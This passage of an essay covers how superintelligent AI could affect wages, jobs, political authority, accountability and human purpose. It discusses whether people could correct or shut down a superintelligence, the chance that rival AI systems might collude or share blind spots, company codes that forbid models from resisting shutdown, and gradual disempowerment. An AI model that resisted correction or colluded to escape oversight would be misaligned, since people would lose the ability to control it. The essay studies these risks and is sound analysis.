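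Low wages also need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also get income from investments and other sources. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. A person can be rich without a wage, but someone with no wage and no assets would depend on what governments or other people chose to give them.

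### Work that people want a person to do

The wage ceiling assumes that buyers don't care who does the work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where they do care. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters as well as artists. Starbucks, for example, automated much of its work and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

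Imas expects this sector to grow as AI makes everything else cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because people can eat only so much and spent their higher incomes on other things. He cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changes in relative prices. He argues that as people get richer, they care more about having things that others want and can't have.

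Two sets of experiments support parts of this argument. In the first, Imas and the economist Kristof Madarasz told some participants that a random group of people would be unable to get a product. This roughly doubled what participants would pay for the same product. They were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In the second, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, and varied how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints, compared with 21% for AI-generated ones.

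These percentages compare a single print with one of many, so they don't measure how much more people pay for human art than for AI art. If a human-made print and an AI print both sold for $100 when copies were plentiful, the human-made print would sell for $144 if it were the only copy, and the AI print for $121. The extra $23 is an advantage for the human artist, but it would not support someone who spent a week on a print when the AI print took a minute. The first set of experiments wasn't about human work, and exclusivity can also come from owning a beach or an old painting.

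#### Whether this demand could employ many people

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how even a mild preference for human work could keep most income flowing to workers. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

$$u(K, L) = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

where $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods they consume and $L$ is the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1. But if $L$ stays at 1 while $K$ grows, another machine-made good soon adds almost nothing. Prices reflect what one more unit of a good is worth to buyers, so spending shifts to human work:

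| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Forethought nevertheless thinks workers' share will probably approach zero, because the model leaves out the invention of new machine-made goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same reasoning to predict that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original version of Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth now because other companies kept inventing new drinks, even though its identity is as hard to copy as ever. A superintelligent AI would presumably be very good at inventing things people want.

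Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. People can't spend the same evening at a concert and on machine-made entertainment, so if that entertainment became good enough, some would skip the concert even if it were free.

In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of economic output. That figure leaves out the teachers and nurses on Imas's list, who matter more for employment because each can look after only a few people, while one singer can entertain millions. But it is less clear that people would insist on human care. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Most would surely choose the better treatment, though they might also want a human nurse to comfort the child.

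A small share of output could still be a lot of money. If output per person rose fiftyfold and workers got 5% of it instead of 60%, the average worker would earn about four times as much as now. Whether most people benefited would depend on how widely the work was spread, because a few famous entertainers could take most of it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for pleasure, but that there are far fewer horses than before cars.

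### Working together with AI

People might also keep their jobs if they and AI together do better work than AI alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

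To improve on an AI's decisions, a person has to know when to overrule it. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person overrules it ten times. If the AI was wrong in three of those ten, the person fixes three errors and introduces seven, which leaves 91 right. To help, the person has to be right more than half the times they overrule it. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find.

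The experiments tested AI systems that are now very old, so the average may be different today. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This suggests that AI can replace a colleague, but the study didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how much the remaining person contributed. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof is better evidence that an expert can add something, at least for now.

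#### Chess after computers

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. For a time, a person working with a computer was stronger than any computer alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were weaker players, but they were skilled at deciding which computer to trust.

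Chess players working with programs lost their advantage over the next decade or so, as the programs improved. The programs made fewer mistakes that a person could recognise, and overruling them usually made the play worse. The period of useful partnership lasted perhaps 15 or 20 years. It could be shorter in fields where AI improves faster, or much longer where goals are less clear than checkmate.

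Human chess has thrived even though programs play better. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, and Forethought notes that people spend more in total to watch people play than to watch programs. This is good evidence that an activity can keep its appeal after machines surpass people at it. It is much weaker evidence about jobs, because most of those members play for fun, some pay to play, and only a tiny number of players make a living from the game.

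### Employment in 2026

Call centres are a likely place for AI to affect employment early, since chatbots can do much of the work. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. For more than a decade before the decline, call centres had been a dependable way into formal office work for people in middle- and lower-income countries.

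In the Philippines, however, the outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry could grow there even while it declines worldwide, because AI may move work between countries as well as replace it. Research cited by Fortune (2026) found that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI may now be making it easier to trade labour across languages in the same way. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky suggests instead that AI may not yet be good enough to do the work.

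A 5.3% fall over nearly three years is far from a collapse, and its timing alone can't show that AI caused it, because companies also changed their hiring after the pandemic and moved more customer service to apps and websites. Even if AI caused the whole fall, it would be little evidence about superintelligence, because the systems involved are well short of it and call centres are only one industry. The fall doesn't favour either side's model, since Smith would expect people to remain employed, and so would Korinek and Suh as long as some necessary tasks still required people. The models differ on what happens once AI can do all the necessary tasks, and no country has reached that point.

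## Who decides, who is responsible and what people live for if machines perform better

AI could make human work cheap and still benefit from human help. Genewein and colleagues considered, but did not adopt, a "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to gain virtually nothing from such help. That might be much harder to achieve than outperforming tens of thousands of experts. People who use AI may still have something to add long after they can no longer compete with it.

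Genewein and colleagues point out that even such a system would need people to direct it towards worthwhile results. Suppose a town can afford either a bridge or a swimming pool. An AI may be better than any engineer at designing both and forecasting how many people would use them, but it also needs information about which one the residents want. The residents can contribute by telling it, but if the AI could predict their answer, it would not need them even for that. The point therefore holds only if there is a reason to ask people even when a machine can predict their answer.

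### Predicting what people want

People are not very good at predicting one another's wishes. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which relatives and other representatives guessed which treatments a patient would want. The guesses were right 68% of the time. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched 69% of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers. Newer models can probably do better.

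The 81% suggests that many people have no settled view to predict. The same person might choose the pool after talking to a neighbour and the bridge after reading an engineer's report. Whoever runs the predictor then has to decide, rather than predict, which choice reflects what that person "really" wants.

Even perfect predictions of what people want would not fully replace asking them. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because the patient's consent makes the operation permissible. Elections reveal what voters want, but they also let voters remove a government. A government that could perfectly predict voters' wishes but held no elections could ignore those wishes.

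But people can choose not to be asked. They do this when they let an app pick the next song, and they might do the same with their savings or their town's budget. An AI could then act on its predictions with real authority, as long as people could withdraw their permission. People would still need to be asked whether they want to hand over their decisions, even if asking about each one might become unnecessary.

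### Competence and authority

The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. An economist may understand the national budget better than almost anyone, but has one vote like everybody else. Adults have a vote because the laws apply to them, and they don't have to pass an exam first.

There is also a good argument for deferring to a better judge. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and a woman is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 19% of questions and only she is right on 4%, so they disagree on 23%. If all she knows is that they disagree, the AI has an 83% chance of being right. It would be irrational for her to stick with her own answer if she wants the right one.

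The philosopher Joseph Raz based a theory of authority on a similar idea. In his theory, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they don't understand its reasoning. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), Raz applies this only where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves. They can do that for weather forecasts, but not for a plan whose results will appear in a century.

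The arithmetic also holds only if the question has a right answer and both judges are looking for it. A patient can defer to her doctor on the facts, accepting that an operation would probably give her two more years, and still decide to refuse it because she would rather spend the time she has at home.

This is less convincing when a decision affects other people. The political philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, so perhaps citizens have a right not to be governed by voters who know nothing about the issues. We require surgeons and pilots to prove their competence. If AI judged public policy far better than voters do, Brennan's argument would seem to support letting it rule.

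The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. AI could take over the predictions, where there are right answers and it would be more accurate, while the people who have to live with the goals would still choose them. But goals and means are hard to separate. Voters may say they want cheaper housing, then find that they care more about the park it would replace. They would need to be able to change the goals as they learned what the policies involved.

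### Whether people could hold a superintelligence to account

Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. For example, most voters don't understand monetary policy, but legislators can question a central bank's governors, consult other economists and change the bank's powers. A superintelligence in charge could reverse this relationship, because it would understand the legislators far better than they understood it.

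Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligence with limited but binding powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correcting it or shutting it down, protection from domination, a limited remit, and resilience under stress. It fails four of them, though better institutions might fix two by keeping its remit narrow and making the arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two problems, that citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions and that it would dominate them, need new political theory. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. On his view, a slave with a kind master is still not free, and neither are citizens who cannot effectively challenge a kind superintelligence.

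Rost also finds that safeguards that normally work separately would begin to fail together. Suppose a court, a legislature and the press each miss one abuse in ten. If their failures are independent, only one abuse in a thousand escapes all three. But if all three miss the same abuses because nobody can understand what the system did, one in ten escapes.

Comparable minds may not always be necessary. Parents have authority over small children who cannot follow their reasons, but society can still hold the parents to account because other adults can judge them. Rival AI systems might fill a similar role by checking one another's work and explaining the faults they find. This would help only if the rivals did not collude or share blind spots, and people would need some way to tell. Rost's requirements are also strict. He treats failing any one of them as enough to reject a proposal, but acknowledges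 that existing institutions don't satisfy all of them perfectly.

Responsibility is a problem even for AI systems that are not in charge of anything. Rost uses political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which an institution must be open about its reasoning, justify its decisions to some forum, and face consequences if it performs badly. An AI can write explanations, and its operators can retrain it or switch it off. But punishment works on people partly because they care about their money, freedom and reputation, and it is unclear what would count as punishment for an AI. So responsibility has to fall on people, possibly the wrong ones.

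In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that the software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term fits Vasquez only partly, because her job was to watch the road. It would fit much better if officials had to approve a superintelligence's decisions without being able to tell good ones from bad. Responsibility would then belong more properly to whoever put the system in place and set its limits.

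### How companies assign authority

AI companies have begun to write rules about who decides. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

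OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model can point this out, but even if it expects the user to change their mind, it should not act as though they already had. The same applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. As Mowshowitz puts it, the AI should warn people when they are being idiots but let them be idiots. The model must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and tell people when it disagrees with them.

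Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. In the draft, Microsoft expects superintelligent AI to surpass people at most tasks within a decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the code makes AI subordinate to humanity and puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence. Models may not expand their own goals or resist shutdown by authorised people, and any AI systems they delegate work to must obey equally strict limits. Users and the businesses that deploy the models cannot override the code's absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on helping with cyberattacks.

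Both companies reject the idea that a more capable system should have more authority. But each gives itself the highest authority over its models. Estlund's distinction applies to companies too, because knowing how to build an AI does not give anyone the right to decide how it treats other people. Someone who never uses the models has no place in the order of authority, even if they lose their job to AI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks. In both cases, the company still decides what to do with the public's views, unless a government requires otherwise.

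The rules are also statements of intent. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, and Microsoft does not plan to use its code to guide development until 2027.

### Losing influence without a hostile AI

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI model obeyed its rules. They point out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its people risks strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced people in all these roles, a government could mistreat them with less risk, even if nobody abolished any rights.

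Each step could be sensible on its own. A company that lets AI make its decisions outperforms one that waits for human managers, so the others follow. A city council that has to approve 1,000 AI recommendations in a 40-hour week has less than two and a half minutes for each. It could reject any of them but will probably approve nearly all, and its members will slowly lose the knowledge they would need to object. When people lose influence in one area, they also become more likely to lose it in another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

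Governments with large oil revenues offer a partial test, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government depends less on its people. But even oil states need human officials and soldiers, so they are a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

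Voters might notice that they are losing influence and use AI to defend their interests, especially if honest AI advisers warned them early. Kulveit and colleagues worry, however, that competition would put any company or country that stopped at a disadvantage. Their argument doesn't show that people will lose influence, but it does show that making each AI system obedient is not enough to prevent it, because a model that faithfully serves a company isn't serving the people the company no longer needs.

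### Purposes that survive being unnecessary

People who kept control and had plenty of money might still wonder what to do with their lives. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time and could now borrow library books for free, but they borrowed about half as many as before. Poverty and worry could explain much of this. Retired people with good pensions are a better comparison, and many of them are happy, though they can look back on years of work that other people needed.

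In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" with extremely advanced technology and good government. He argues that losing their jobs would be only part of the problem for its inhabitants, because technology could also remove the practical reason for many hobbies and chores. Nobody would have to exercise to stay healthy if a pill worked as well, or study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brain.

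In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but fears that automation will break the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers two responses. People could merge with technology to keep up with it, or they could find meaning in games and other activities that don't depend on being useful. He prefers the second.

That idea owes much to the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could get the ball into the hole more easily by carrying it there, but they accept rules that forbid this because without them there would be no game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need and computers already hold all scientific knowledge. One inhabitant wants to make discoveries, so he works on scientific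 problems without looking up the answers, just as people solve crosswords without checking the solutions. Suits argues that this man is playing a game.

A machine cannot make such an activity pointless by being better at it. A helicopter can put a woman on top of a mountain, but it can't climb the mountain for her. Suits himself saw a difficulty, though. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia learning that they have only been playing games. Most of them decide life is not worth living unless they are doing something useful.

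Whether they would be right depends on what they wanted from their work. A researcher looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease wants patients to recover. If AI finds the cure ten years earlier, that aim is achieved, although the researcher loses the chance to find it. The loss may hurt, but it would not justify making patients wait. Other aims require a person's own effort. Someone who wants to learn the cello doesn't achieve that when a machine plays it beautifully.

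Few people are strictly necessary even now. If a hospital had 50 good applicants for a nursing job, any of the 49 it turned down would have given patients much the same care. The nurse who got the job can still find it deeply meaningful, because she cared for the patients and somebody had to. AI would remove the need for a person to do the work, but people might still find meaning in doing it themselves. It is hard to know how much they would miss being needed, because no society has tried living without that need.

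Other people can also give someone a purpose that no machine could take over. A man who has promised to speak at his brother's wedding can't keep the promise by sending a robot with a better speech. Bostrom thinks customs and commitments like this could give people in a solved world many tasks that only they could do. These purposes may be more satisfying than games, because neglecting them would let someone else down. But they depend on people continuing to want things from one another, and some people might stop if AI companions became good enough.

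### Mathematics after the AI proofs

Mathematics is an early test of these ideas, because AI now proves theorems that mathematicians could not. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and reading it at ten seconds a line would take nearly 24 years of full-time work. Far fewer people will therefore understand why the hypothesis is true, although everyone can know that it is.

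The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand it, not just to produce theorems. In 1976, a computer had helped to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. Thurston thought the controversy that followed came mainly from a desire to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about the result. On this view, mathematicians still have much of their work to do if nobody can follow a correct proof.

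The 2026 results give some support to this view for now. The experts who graded AI answers for First Proof found the explanations weaker than the mathematics. AI may soon explain proofs better than most mathematicians do, but readers will still have to work through the explanations themselves to benefit from them.

People might also keep a role in mathematics by choosing problems. Alpöge pointed Claude in a promising direction, and OpenAI's large batch of results began with problems that people had posed. People may lose this role if it depends on skill, because AI could learn to predict which problems will lead to important discoveries. But mathematicians could still choose problems because they find them beautiful or want to understand them, and they could treat an AI's better judgement as advice when making that choice.

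In an essay written before these proofs, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh asked how a machine that could prove hard theorems would change what mathematicians value. Mathematicians have long admired people who solve famous problems, partly because so few can. If machines routinely solved such problems, this source of prestige might disappear, and mathematicians might give more credit to good questions and clear explanations.

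A change like this could be painful. Thurston recalled that early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject. Some advised students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out", though he did not think it was exhausted. He had published results without passing on the way of thinking behind them, and people had little reason to stay if he was going to answer the remaining questions first. Later, when he worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others understand and contribute, and that field grew.

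AI could have the same effect on many subjects at once. Students might see no reason to spend five years on a problem that a machine could solve in an afternoon. But most mathematics students already spend their time proving things that other people proved long ago. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and teachers still ask students to prove it so that they will understand it too.
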